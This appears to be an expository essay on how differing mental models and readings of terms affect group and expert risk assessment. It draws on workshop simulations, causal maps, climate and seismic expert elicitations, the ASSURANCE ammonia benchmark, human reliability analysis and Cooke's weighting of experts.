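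*The effectiveness of risk assessments in risk workshops* (Bellora-Bienengräber, Harten and Meyer, 2022) presents a second version of the same team's model, in which the agents think differently. Instead of calculating probabilities, each agent adjusts its beliefs until they fit together as well as possible. A new fact may change nothing for many rounds and then suddenly move an agent from "low" to "high". Because the agents start with different facts, the same news can change one agent's view but not another's. Some groups stayed split even after sharing all their facts.

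The table gives the share of risks that the groups classified correctly when the leader followed the majority.

| When the discussion stopped | High risks, probability agents | Low risks, probability agents | High risks, coherence agents | Low risks, coherence agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one stable round | 1% | 100% | 96% | 44% |
| After five | 61% | 81% | 92% | 57% |
| After ten | 81% | 75% | 89% | 68% |
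| After every piece had come up | not tested | not tested | 86% | 88% |

Harten and colleagues advise companies to allow longer discussions if they want to avoid missing high risks. With the coherence agents, longer discussions make high risks slightly more likely to be missed, while low risks are judged more accurately. This is because these agents assume a risk is high when they know little about it, whereas the probability agents start out assuming it is low. So the advice depends on how people treat what they don't know. The students and mechanics who barely noticed the missing branches of a fault tree behaved more like the probability agents, which is a weak reason to take the original advice seriously.

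The two versions also differ in how reliable consensus is. Coherence agents reached consensus in 60% of their discussions, and it was right 98% of the time. When the probability agents stopped at their first consensus, they were right about 76% of the risks overall and only 58% of the high ones. A facilitator whose nine participants agree would need to know which kind of agent they resemble to judge how much to trust the consensus.

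The probability agents classified 89% of risks correctly when worried agents were more likely to speak next, compared with 78% when the order was random. But speakers in the runs that favoured worried agents also chose what to say differently, favouring the information they thought most alarming, so the gain may have come as much from what was said as from who spoke. Among the coherence agents, favouring worried speakers made the assessment of high risks better and that of low risks worse.

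Harten and colleagues acknowledge that they simulate one risk at a time and leave out hidden agendas. A more serious omission for the question of mental models is that the agents never misunderstand each other. When one agent reports on production costs, all eight listeners file the report under production costs. If each of the 27 pieces of information has to reach eight listeners, there are 216 chances for a mistake. At an error rate of 5%, about eleven reports would end up in the wrong place, and the group could still reach a consensus without anyone noticing.

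The simulation also can't represent someone like the surveyor who knows about the drains, who brings up a factor the programmers hadn't thought of. Everything that matters to the risk is one of the 27 pieces of information, and at least one agent already holds each piece.

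## Studies that draw each person's causal picture

The programmers of the simulated workshops could look up what every agent believed after every round. Researchers can't do that with people, so to compare mental models they have to ask people to describe or draw what they think causes what.

### Getting the picture onto paper

One method is an open interview, which the researcher later turns into a diagram. Risk researchers often interview people exposed to a hazard and compare their beliefs with those of experts. *A qualitative study of the knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors of people*, which concerns diesel exhaust in British Columbia workplaces, took the experts' beliefs from published research. It mentions a study of flood preparedness that instead interviewed staff of the US Army Corps of Engineers. Published research is convenient, but it tends to give a single expert picture, so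 any disagreement among the experts may be lost before the comparison starts.

People can also draw the diagram themselves. In an influence diagram, an arrow means that one thing affects another. A cognitive map, or causal map, usually adds a plus sign if more of the cause brings more of the effect, and a minus sign if it brings less. A fuzzy cognitive map also gives each arrow a weight between −1 and 1. To see what a change would do, the analyst raises the value of one concept, updates the others using the weights, and repeats the update until the values settle.

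*Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* reports that people who consider every possible pair of concepts produce larger causal maps, with many more links, than people who draw freehand. They also find the work burdensome. Ten concepts make 45 pairs, or 90 questions if the direction of the arrow matters. A dense map may therefore reflect a person's rich picture of the problem, or only the method used to elicit it.

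The circumstances of an interview also affect the causal map it produces. Lynam and colleagues imagine a river manager who is pressed for time and considers his interviewers irrelevant. He will probably answer quickly from long experience. Someone who has time to spare and is worried about the river may work through the causes more carefully. If the researcher interviews each of them once, part of the difference between their maps will come from their circumstances that day.

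Even a rough map of a person's causal beliefs can be informative, because people act on those beliefs. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* cites a study in which people's beliefs about what causes climate change predicted the policies they preferred.

### Two maps and their average

Suppose Eva and Finn work in a chemical plant, and each draws a fuzzy cognitive map with the concepts "alarms", "attention" and "accidents". Eva thinks alarms keep operators attentive, and attentive operators have fewer accidents. Finn agrees that attention reduces accidents, but thinks alarms tire operators until they stop paying attention.

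An analyst can write each map as a matrix, with causes in the rows and effects in the columns. Each cell contains Eva's weight, Finn's weight and their average.

| Cause | Effect on alarms | Effect on attention | Effect on accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 0 / 0 / 0 | +0.6 / −0.6 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Attention | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | −0.5 / −0.5 / −0.5 |
| Accidents | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

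Multiplying the weights along a path gives the indirect effect. On Eva's map, more alarms lead to fewer accidents (0.6 × −0.5 = −0.3), and on Finn's they lead to more (−0.6 × −0.5 = +0.3). On the averaged map, alarms have no effect on anything, although Eva and Finn both believe they do.

Eva used "alarms" to mean the number of sensors fitted in the plant, and Finn used it to mean how often a siren goes off, so they can both be right. If the analyst splits the concept in two and keeps both weights, sensors raise attention by 0.6 and sirens lower it by 0.6. The analyst can then ask something neither had considered, which is how much more often the sirens would go off if the plant fitted more sensors. If that weight is 0.5, the total effect of sensors on attention is 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.3, so new sensors still help, but only half as much as Eva thought.

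The same kind of mistake can create a path as well as delete one. Say Eva uses "confidence" to mean skill and draws an arrow to it from "training", while Finn uses it to mean cockiness and draws an arrow from it to "shortcuts". On the merged map, training leads to shortcuts, although nobody at the plant thinks so.

Zeros are also hard to interpret. In the split map, Eva has no arrow from sirens to attention. She may think there is no effect, or she may never have considered one. The analyst could quickly find out by asking her. If the analyst instead treats her blank as a zero and averages it with Finn's −0.6, the weight halves to −0.3.

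### Measuring how alike two maps are

A simple measure of distance adds up the differences between two matrices, cell by cell. Eva's and Finn's matrices differ in one cell, by 1.2. The largest possible difference is 2 in each of the six cells that link separate concepts, or 12 in total, so their maps are only 10% of the maximum distance apart, even though they would give opposite advice about alarms. Under a measure that ignores plus and minus signs, their maps would be identical.

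*Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* mentions more general distance measures, which work if everyone uses the same variables. If people have chosen their own words, the analyst first has to translate their maps into a common set of concepts. If the analyst files Eva's and Finn's concepts together under "alarms", the analyst will never find out that they meant different things.

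Researchers can avoid the translation by giving everyone the same concepts. Resick, Murase and colleagues (2010), in *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*, did this with 56 teams of four students, who ran a city in the computer game SimCity 4. Each student had a separate job, such as looking after the budget or the power supply. After three rounds, an earthquake struck the city. Two rounds later, every student considered the same ten decisions in three ways:

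- Networks: they rated how closely each of the 45 pairs of decisions was related. A program called Pathfinder turned the ratings into a network, and a score called C compared two networks on a scale from 0 (no links in common) to 1 (the same links).
- Rankings: they put the ten decisions in order of priority.
- Ratings: they scored the importance of each decision separately.

For each method, Resick and colleagues measured how similar team members' answers were to one another. They also measured how close those answers were, on average, to the answers of three experts from the research team, and called this quality. If all three methods measure the same thing, teams that score high on one should score high on the others.

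| Methods compared | Correlation for similarity | Correlation for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and rankings | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Networks and ratings | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Rankings and ratings | 0.02 | 0.37 |

The measures mostly don't agree. Even at the highest correlation, 0.42, one measure accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other (0.42² = 0.18). With about 50 teams, these figures are rough, and a measured 0.02 is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.3. Even 0.3 would be low for two measures that researchers have used under the same name.

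A form on which risk panel members enter a value for each node resembles the ratings more than the networks, because members judge one item at a time and don't describe how the items connect. If the result from students playing a game carries over to risk panels, members whose numbers agree may well have quite different pictures of how the items are linked.

Only the results of the network method were related to how well the teams did. Teams with networks closer to the experts' responded faster to the earthquake and ended up with larger populations. The closer networks may not have come first, because the students rated the pairs after two of the three rounds that followed the earthquake, and teams that had responded well may have learned from it. The students rated only how related two decisions were, not the direction or sign of the relationship, so Eva and Finn would both have given "alarms"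 and "attention" the highest score.

### Sixteen climate scientists

For a study published in 1995, Morgan and Keith interviewed 16 US climate scientists individually. They asked about quantities including climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. A single figure for climate sensitivity summarises a causal picture. Doubling carbon dioxide would by itself warm the planet by about 1.2°C, but that warming causes other changes that amplify or reduce it. If f is the combined strength of these feedbacks, the sensitivity is 1.2 / (1 − f).

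Suppose one scientist puts cloud feedback at 0.1 and all other feedbacks together at 0.5, while another puts each at 0.3. Both have f = 0.6 and get the same estimate, 1.2 / 0.4 = 3°C. If new satellite data then showed that clouds contribute nothing, the first scientist's estimate would fall to 1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4°C and the second's to 1.2 / 0.7, or about 1.7°C.

Morgan and Keith also used a type of question that could reveal such a difference. CCSP's *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US Climate Change Science Program, explains it with an example. Someone who gives a 50% chance to a certain amount of warming by 2020 can also be asked what probability they might give after five more years of data. The answer depends on which uncertainties they expect the data to resolve. CCSP adds that most people find such questions hard, and advises against using them in public, where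 they tend to cause confusion.

In a later round of interviews, reported in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010) asked 14 leading climate scientists what contributed most to their uncertainty about future temperatures. All 14 ranked cloud feedbacks first. This ranking is useful to research funders, but it doesn't show whether the scientists have the same effect in mind. Clouds both reflect sunlight and trap heat, so one scientist could rank them first because they might speed up warming, and another because they might slow it down.

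Designing such interviews takes many months, according to CCSP, partly because the questions have to suit the way each expert thinks about the problem. Sometimes the designers offer several ways to answer. Answers are hard to compare when each expert uses their own causal picture, but requiring everyone to use the same form makes some experts translate their thoughts into somebody else's picture.

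CCSP judges from past elicitations that differences in how experts interpreted a question sometimes mattered at least as much as the format for giving probabilities. This is practitioners' impression, not a measurement. CCSP also thinks careful pilot testing can remove most of the problem, which seems optimistic given how many ambiguities remained after checking in the reef study. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* of two flame retardants, the experts complained that differences in how they interpreted the questions may have affected the answers. They also wanted an "I don't know" option, because "very low confidence" meant something different to them.

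### Drawing the picture together

Group model building goes further than interviews because the people who know the problem build the model together, with a facilitator. They list the factors, draw the links and discuss drafts. The facilitator asks for other explanations and tries to make sure everyone's knowledge is considered. In system dynamics, changing people's mental models is usually part of the purpose. Doyle and Ford describe mental models as the "product" that modellers get from their clients, take apart, add to and give back.

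It is hard to tell whether building a model together brings the members' pictures closer. Researchers can compare maps from before and after the workshop, but Doyle and Ford warn that asking people for a mental model can itself change it. To separate the effect of the modelling from the effect of the drawing, a trial needs a second set of groups who draw the same maps but talk without building a model, and preferably a third set who draw only at the end.

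Maps drawn in the last ten minutes of a workshop can't show whether a change lasts. If people make up their mental models on the spot, as Lynam and colleagues suspect, everyone may draw something like the group's diagram while it is still on the wall, but six months later draw what they would have drawn before the workshop. They could also draw the group's diagram from memory and still decide about the pump as they always did, so a good follow-up would have them make a decision as well as draw a map.

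Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) compared the diagrams people drew before and after using RiskLens, a tool for assessing the risks of AI products. RiskLens searches 2,034 past incidents for those most relevant to a new product. It also offers scenarios of what might go wrong, ideas for reducing the risk, and ratings of likelihood, harm and urgency. Each of the 21 participants, all familiar with AI, picked or invented a product and drew how they would assess its risks. After using the tool, they could revise the drawing if they felt their approach had changed.

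The participants rated their revised plans higher on all eleven scales, which included clarity, completeness and confidence. One participant had started with technical risks and added ethics, governance and bias. Another turned a list of risks into a procedure for brainstorming scenarios, then rating and prioritizing them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group and that nobody independent judged the plans. The tool may not have caused the changes, since participants might have expanded their plans after an hour of thinking about the product without it.

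The diagrams record how a person assesses a risk, not what the person thinks would cause the harm, so they don't show a mental model in the sense used here. Two people could draw the same procedure and disagree about every cause. Some of the new steps, such as scenarios and ratings, are features of the tool, so the participants may have come to think more like its designers, and in that sense more like each other. Tang and colleagues did not measure whether the participants' diagrams became more alike, which would have been hard because the participants were assessing different products.

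The participants' comments may be more informative than their drawings. One pointed out that an incident about the use of personal data might not apply to a company that already has its users' consent. Based on comments like this, Tang and colleagues added 13 features, including existing safeguards, vulnerable groups and the country's rules, to the eight that RiskLens had used to compare products with incidents. But they note that some information is lost in the process. The new feature records whether a safeguard is present, but not the participant's explanation of why it would make the incident irrelevant.

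### Pooling maps

The workshop on Australian forest fires produced 13 diagrams, which the organisers combined into one showing the most common themes and links. *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* points out that nearly everything in the combined diagram is connected to everything else, and that the only missing link is between climate and fire. Such a diagram is hard to test because it rules out almost nothing.

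Pooling can easily have this effect even when each person draws only a few arrows. Suppose 13 people each independently have a 20% chance of drawing any given link. The chance that at least one of them draws it is 1 − 0.8¹³, or about 95%. A pooled map that keeps every link anyone drew will therefore contain nearly all the possible links, although each person left out about four in five. Keeping only the links that at least seven people drew avoids this, but it also removes the drains, which only one surveyor knew about.

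The fire workshop's organisers concluded that one of the main benefits of having several diagrams was comparing them, rather than reaching a consensus. Comparison can clear up ambiguous words and show where people's experience differs. But if one diagram implies clearing undergrowth and another implies spending the money on fire engines, the decision-maker has to choose and may reasonably want a single answer.

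Resick and colleagues' results give some support for preserving variety. Once they took the quality of the networks into account, teams whose members had similar networks did not respond significantly faster to the earthquake or end with significantly larger populations. Teams with better networks responded much faster when their members' networks differed most, but almost no faster when those networks were most alike. It isn't clear why, and the analysis used only 42 teams, but it gives no reason to treat convergence as a success in itself.

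Members' maps become more alike both when a group learns about the drains and when it forgets them, so a measure of similarity can't distinguish the two. It would help to list the links that only one person drew at the start, and note whether the group adopted each one, rejected it for a reason or never discussed it. Adopting a link spreads what one person knew, and rejecting one may correct a mistake. If the group never discussed a link, it has probably lost something by converging.

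### One diagram, several readings

Perhaps people don't need the same picture to work together. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer published a study of a zoology museum at Berkeley in the early twentieth century. The museum's scientists depended on amateur collectors and trappers, who had their own reasons for taking part. Both sides used maps of California with the same outline, but the collectors' maps showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps shaded in zones of plant and animal life. Star and Griesemer called such things *boundary objects*. Each group can use them in its own way, but everyone still recognises them as the same thing.

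A plumber can use a diagram of the cellar to decide what to inspect, an insurer to decide what to ask the owner, and the owner to decide whom to call. They may each read "pump fails" differently and still be able to do their jobs. Insisting on a definition at the first meeting might only waste an hour or discourage someone who doesn't think in terms of pumps.

The museum did, however, require its collectors to follow instructions for preserving animals and recording where and when they had caught them. Collectors could disagree with the zoologists about why a squirrel was worth having. But if some had recorded where they caught an animal and others where they camped, the zoologists would have drawn their zones in the wrong places.

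A risk estimate combines people's contributions in much the same way, and it can be badly wrong if they read a term differently. Suppose the insurer wants the chance that water gets in and the pump stops for any reason. She puts the chance of water getting in at 20% and asks the plumber for the chance that the pump fails. He takes "pump fails" to mean that the motor jams, and writes 5%. The result is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. If he had included power cuts, it would have been about 3%, as in the original fault tree.

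To check whether the difference matters, the panel can calculate the result under both readings and compare each with the risk level at which the decision would change. If the owner would buy a backup battery at any risk above 0.5%, he should buy it on either reading, and the panel can move on. If he would buy it only above 2%, the plumber and the insurer need to talk before anyone multiplies their numbers.

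## Engineering studies that compared analysts and panels

A risk analysis of a chemical works can have hundreds of labels, and the authorities who read it seldom have a second analysis to compare it with. From the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised benchmark exercises in which several teams analysed the same system separately and then compared their results. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) covers four of these exercises, on system reliability, failures with a common cause, human error and event sequences.

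In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) recall an early exercise on systems reliability in which each team put an error range around its own estimate. These ranges were much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates, so a reader of only one team's report would have had little idea how far another team's estimate might differ.

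### Seven teams and an ammonia store

Lauridsen and colleagues reported on ASSURANCE, a later exercise that ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven European teams analysed an ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser plant. The store had one 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank and ten 100-tonne pressurised tanks, and ammonia arrived by ship, truck and pipeline. The teams had the same documents, made one visit to the site and saw the same answers to their questions.

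Each team began by listing the hazards. The lists differed in many details, though every team found the most important events. The teams also discovered they meant different things by "catastrophic event" and "likely event", much as Kent's colleagues had with "serious possibility". Each team then estimated the risk from the accidents on its own list and from eleven reference accidents that every team had to include.

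Six teams calculated how often each accident would happen. The seventh counted how many independent things would have to go wrong first, without considering how likely each was, so a thick steel wall and a flimsy valve counted as one barrier each. This team ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents, while the other six all ranked it as the least likely.

The six teams that calculated frequencies agreed fairly well on the ranking, but their figures for a single accident could differ by a factor of more than 20,000.

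### The same failure rate for different lengths of pipe

The estimates for a break in a 10-inch refrigerated pipe show how such a gap can arise. Team 4 expected one break in 50 million years and Team 5 one in about 14,000 years, which is 3,500 times as often. Yet the teams used almost the same break frequency for each metre of pipe, 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ a year for Team 4 and 0.88 × 10⁻⁷ for Team 5. But Team 4 assessed 100 metres of pipe and assumed it was in use for 20 hours a year, while Team 5 assessed 800 metres in constant use. The length accounts for a factor of 8 and the hours for nearly 440.

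The organisers then asked everyone to repeat the calculation for 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year. Team 4 got 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ and Team 5 got 8.0 × 10⁻⁷. Team 4's answer, which had been far lower than Team 5's, was now about 12% higher.

The formula for reading and belief requires this comparison, which holds the question fixed and lets only the teams' opinions vary. The comparison is imperfect because, although how much pipe "the pipe" includes depends on how the teams read the term, the number of hours it runs is a fact about the plant that its operators could have told both teams.

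The table gives the ratio of the six teams' highest estimate to their lowest for seven of the reference accidents. For some of the other accidents, the organisers also fixed the number of deliveries, and the time or number of tanks in use.

| Accident | Before the common assumptions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch refrigerated pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
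| 20-inch refrigerated pipe breaks | 100 | 15 |
| Connection to a ship breaks or comes apart | 1,400 | 620 |
| Connection to a truck breaks or comes apart | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the differences shrank to a factor of between 10 and 100, except for the truck connection. Their own figures for the ship connection and the truck's tank show that this is too generous. Across all eleven accidents, the spread narrowed in seven, stayed the same in one and widened in three. Agreeing on the question greatly reduced the differences for the pipes but helped much less for the connections and tanks.

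Nearly all the widening for the truck's tank comes from Team 5, whose estimate rose from 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The team had used a failure rate of 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ for a tank that is there all year, so applying the agreed exposure of 15 hours a year should have given about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. Lauridsen and colleagues don't explain the jump. The team may have made a slip or misread the clarifying instruction.

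Part of the original problem came from how the organisers chose the reference accidents. They took them from the team that counted barriers, a method in which pipe length makes no difference, so the descriptions didn't need to specify the length of "the pipe". The wording became ambiguous only when teams that estimated risk differently tried to use it.

### The team that added three causes

Estimates for the truck connection remained widely spread because of Team 3. It split the accident into four causes: the loading arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or somebody joins the flanges badly. Published failure data existed only for the broken arm, so the team had to guess at the other three, and those guesses dominated its total. Even with the common assumptions, its estimate was 350 times the next highest. Without it, the remaining five estimates differ by a factor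 of 40.

Lauridsen and colleagues call Team 3's figure exceptionally pessimistic, and it may have been. But the accident on the list was "rupture or disconnection", which would seem to include a truck driving off with the hose attached. The other teams' published rates may or may not have already covered such accidents, and discarding the high figure would make the teams agree without settling that question. The result also counts against the idea that adding a factor always improves a model, because the factors Team 3 added were the ones it knew least about.

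Two teams took a rupture rate for the refrigerated tank from the same source, but their figures differed by a factor of 50 because one had classed the tank as having a protective outer shell and the other as having full containment. Team 3 avoided some of this difficulty by applying, unprompted, the remedy of giving a value under each reading. It gave one in a million a year for a leak that the outer wall would hold and one in 25 million for a leak that would escape.

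### Three meanings of "catastrophic rupture"

The teams also had to calculate how far a dangerous cloud of ammonia would spread. For a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some assumed that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, so the ammonia escaped only by evaporating through the damaged roof. One team assumed that 40% of the roof gave way.

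For still night-time weather, the teams calculated distances of 250 to 4,755 metres to a concentration that would kill 1% of people. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute this range mainly to the teams' different definitions of the accident. They give the accident's definition five stars for its importance to the calculated risk, more than they give any of the frequency estimates.

The spread was even wider for a ruptured ship's tank, from 65 metres to 10,000. The teams disagreed about how much liquid ammonia evaporates when it lands on water. Some thought 8% would and others as much as 60%, and the experiments and publications they relied on didn't settle the matter. Better wording would have done little to resolve this difference of belief, which needs research on ammonia. A chart showing only the range of distances would make it look just like the difference over "catastrophic rupture".

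Such differences matter to people who live near the plant, because under rules like the French ones, a planner would set the zone around it based on the distance at which people might die. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, one team's results imply a zone of 570 metres and another's a zone of 3,800 metres. Lauridsen and colleagues found that the choice of team could affect a planning decision more than the choice between national approaches.

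The ASSURANCE teams probably misunderstood more about the plant than analysts ordinarily would. As Lauridsen and colleagues acknowledge, the teams had little contact with the plant's staff, who would have known the length of the pipes and the type of tank. But an ordinary analysis has only one team, so nobody would notice if it misunderstood something.

### How much time does the operator have?

Human reliability analysis estimates the chance that people will make a mistake, such as failing to open a valve in time. The Joint Research Centre held an exercise on this. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) reports that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part.

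Many of the methods start from a basic error rate and adjust it for factors such as stress, training and the time available. SPAR-H, a method developed for US nuclear regulators, assigns a basic probability of 0.001 to a mistake in carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies this by 10 if the operator has barely enough time, and by 0.1 if the operator has at least five times as long as the action takes.

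In a hypothetical accident, a tank starts to leak, an alarm sounds 20 minutes later, and the damage is done 24 minutes after the leak began. Closing the valve takes four minutes. An analyst who counts from the start of the leak finds that the operator has 24 minutes, six times what is needed, and calculates an error probability of 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. One who counts from the alarm finds four minutes, which is barely enough, and calculates 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. The analysts agree on when each event happened, but their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

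A form might record this as a disagreement about the operator's skill. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes a similar problem with teachers, who may think equally well of an essay and still give it different marks. Agreement among the teachers doesn't establish that the mark is right. That requires comparing it with something else, such as how much the pupil knows.

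Boring and colleagues were preparing for the International HRA Empirical Study (HRA stands for human reliability analysis), in which teams used different methods to predict how operators would cope with simulated accidents. Real crews then went through the accidents in a simulator at Halden in Norway, and an independent group compared the crews' performance with the predictions. In *Lessons learned on benchmarking from the international human reliability analysis empirical study*, Boring, Forester and colleagues identify this comparison with data as the study's main difference from earlier benchmarks, which had mostly compared methods with one another.

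In a later US study with nine teams, the organisers assigned several of the methods to two teams each, which makes it possible to separate the effect of a method from the effect of the people using it. Teams using the same method could still arrive at quite different probabilities. Much of this difference seems to come from how each team pictured the accident before choosing any numbers. To measure how much, the organisers would need to have the teams repeat their estimates with an agreed starting time and task, as the ammonia teams did with the pipes.

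Even tests with real crews can't always show which analyst is right about a rare mistake. If ten crews try to close the valve in the example, the chance that all ten succeed is 90% if the true error rate is 0.01 and 99.9% if it is 0.0001, so ten successes would barely distinguish between the two analysts' estimates. The studies also included questions to the teams about what would make each action hard and how the crews would go about it. These questions helped because a single run can show that an analyst was wrong to expect the crew to be waiting for an alarm, whatever happens to the valve.

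### Two maps of the earthquake hazard

In the 1980s, two large projects estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States, meaning how often the ground at each site would shake harder than a given level. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory carried out one with funding from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity companies' research body, carried out the other. For many of the same sites, Livermore's mean hazard was much higher than EPRI's, though the medians were closer.

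A seismic hazard estimate has two main parts. One group of experts judges where earthquakes will occur, how often, and how large they will be. A second group, the ground-motion experts, judges how strongly an earthquake of a given size will shake the ground at a given distance. Strong earthquakes are rare in the eastern states, so both groups had few records to use. One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts used a model that predicted far stronger shaking than the others' models, and his input raised the average.

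Suppose, using invented numbers, that four experts' models put the chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 a year and the fifth expert's puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is still 1 in 100,000. The mean is (4 × 0.00001 + 0.001) / 5 = 0.000208, or about 1 in 4,800, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of it. The starfish estimates had behaved the same way, but no one could check the shaking estimates by sending a diver to count, and owners might have had to spend a great deal on strengthening reactors.

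An expert making such an estimate could misread its terms. The "distance" to an earthquake may mean the distance to the epicentre or to the nearest part of the fault that broke. The "peak" shaking may be the larger of two horizontal measurements or their average. The fifth expert may have misread a term, or he may have believed that the ground would shake harder.

The regulators, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to examine what had gone wrong. In its 1997 guidance, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, the committee concluded that the differences between such studies came more from procedure than from the science. By then Livermore had repeated its expert elicitation with a revised method, and its average hazard estimates had fallen much closer to EPRI's.

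The committee wanted everyone in a study to know which role they had. A proponent argues for a particular model. An evaluator weighs all the models, including any of their own, and a resource expert supplies data without judging the result. In the most demanding studies, a technical facilitator/integrator runs the panel and is responsible for combining its views, and other specialists review the process throughout. In a series of workshops, panel members go through the data, hear the proponents and see what their own first estimates imply for the hazard.

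A facilitator in this role is supposed to understand the subject well enough to tell when two experts are answering different questions. He might ask the fifth expert to explain the model the other four prefer, and ask them to explain his. If one of them can't, or explains it using the wrong kind of distance, the group can deal with that before anyone argues about the number. An expert who then sees that his input supplies 96% of the answer has a good reason to check it, though he is still free to keep it.

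Using a facilitator costs much more than sending out a questionnaire, and a persuasive facilitator could talk an expert out of a sound minority view. The second round with Livermore's experts suggests that better questions and feedback can matter a lot, but it wasn't a controlled test, because the questions, the feedback and the state of knowledge had all changed since the first.

### What is a panel for?

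The committee wanted a study to represent the range of views that the wider technical community would hold if it had gone through the same workshops. Five people are a poor sample of a community. If hardly anybody else holds the fifth expert's view, giving him a fifth of the weight makes that view look much more common than it is. The committee suggested that an outlier on a panel of five might properly get a weight of 1/100 (quoted in Cooke and Goossens, 2008, *TU Delft expert judgment data base*).

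In the invented example, this would lower the average from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 50,000, so a decision about who is typical of the profession can change the estimated hazard tenfold. Some such correction makes sense if the aim is to describe the profession because, as Morgan explained, organisers tend to invite every school of thought, however rare.

Cooke and Goossens call this aim a census, and distinguish it from two others. In a political consensus, the organisers invite equal numbers from the groups with a stake in the result and give them equal weight. In a rational consensus, which Cooke and Goossens prefer, the panel and its sponsors agree on a method for combining the answers before they see the result. Anyone who objects afterwards has to show that the method broke a rule of good science. The experts needn't adopt the result as their own belief. Cooke and Goossens don't think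 an elicitation should try to make experts agree, since scientists come to agree through research.

Their method weights experts by how well they do on test questions from their own field, like the ones in the study of the Skua aircraft. For each question, the expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, another with a 50% chance and another with a 95% chance. This creates four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If there are N questions and the shares that actually fall into the intervals are s₁ to s₄, the analyst calculates

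2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)],

where an empty interval counts as zero. The larger the result, the worse the fit. A standard statistical table (chi-square, with three degrees of freedom) turns it into the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the calibration score.

The analyst also scores how narrow the expert's intervals are, because an expert could avoid being wrong about a pipe's lifetime by giving a very wide interval. The weight is the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst sets the cutoff to give the combined panel the best score.

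Cooke and Goossens review 45 panels. In 27 of them, the weighted combination scored better than both a simple average and the best single expert. In 15, it was identical to the best expert, who had received all the weight. The simple average scored highest in one panel and the best expert in two. However, the same test questions were used to set the weights and to judge the combinations. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that forecasting methods always do better on the data used to set them up.

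### When a member has misread the question

Neither approach has a separate box for an expert who has misunderstood. What happens to that person depends on where the misreading occurs.

Suppose an expert answers ten test questions, and the truth falls five times in each of the two middle intervals. The formula gives 2.1, and her calibration score is 0.55. Now suppose she inverts a ratio in three of the questions, as some of the Skua experts may have done, and the truth falls below her lowest value each time. If the counts become 3, 4, 3 and 0, the formula gives 7.4 and her score drops to 0.06. Although she knows as much as before, she loses about nine-tenths of her weight on every question in the study, or all of it if the cutoff is higher than 0.06.

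For one of the 45 panels, on the risk of investing in property, Cooke and Goossens left out each of the 16 test questions in turn and recalculated the weights. For half of the questions, this changed the combined forecast by about as much as the experts differed from one another.

If the expert instead misreads only the question that the study is about, her score on the test questions won't reveal the mistake. The method may then give her wrong answer most of the weight because she did so well on the test questions. In another panel, on how radioactive material moves through soil, all the experts did badly on the test questions. Cooke and Goossens looked for the cause, found none, and attributed the scores to a small panel and bad luck. Badly worded questions could produce the same scores, though there is no sign that this happened.

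Under the committee's approach, the misreading would probably make the expert an outlier, and she would have to explain her answer at a workshop, which gives her a much better chance of finding the mistake. If nobody finds it, the facilitator will treat her answer as a rare opinion and may give it a small weight. A small weight limits the damage, but the study will still report a view that no one in the profession holds. A misreading shared by the whole panel is worse, because the facilitator will see no outlier to question.

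Giving a small weight to an outlier who has read the question correctly is also risky. The surveyor who knew about the drains was an outlier on the panel, and perhaps among surveyors generally, but only his view was based on what the water did in that street. Weighting panelists by their answers to test questions could protect his view if the questions were about drains, but not if they were about pumps.

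To guard against misreading, Cooke and Goossens try out their questions on one expert, then usually hold a meeting where all the experts discuss the issues before answering alone. *Formal Expert Judgement* (Simola, Mengolini and Bolado-Lavin, 2005) repeats two rules for writing questions from an earlier guide by Cooke and Goossens. The questions should ask for quantities that somebody could in principle observe, and they should fit the way the expert already organises the subject. The second rule might have helped the ammonia teams, who had some trouble with accident descriptions written for a method that most of them didn't use.

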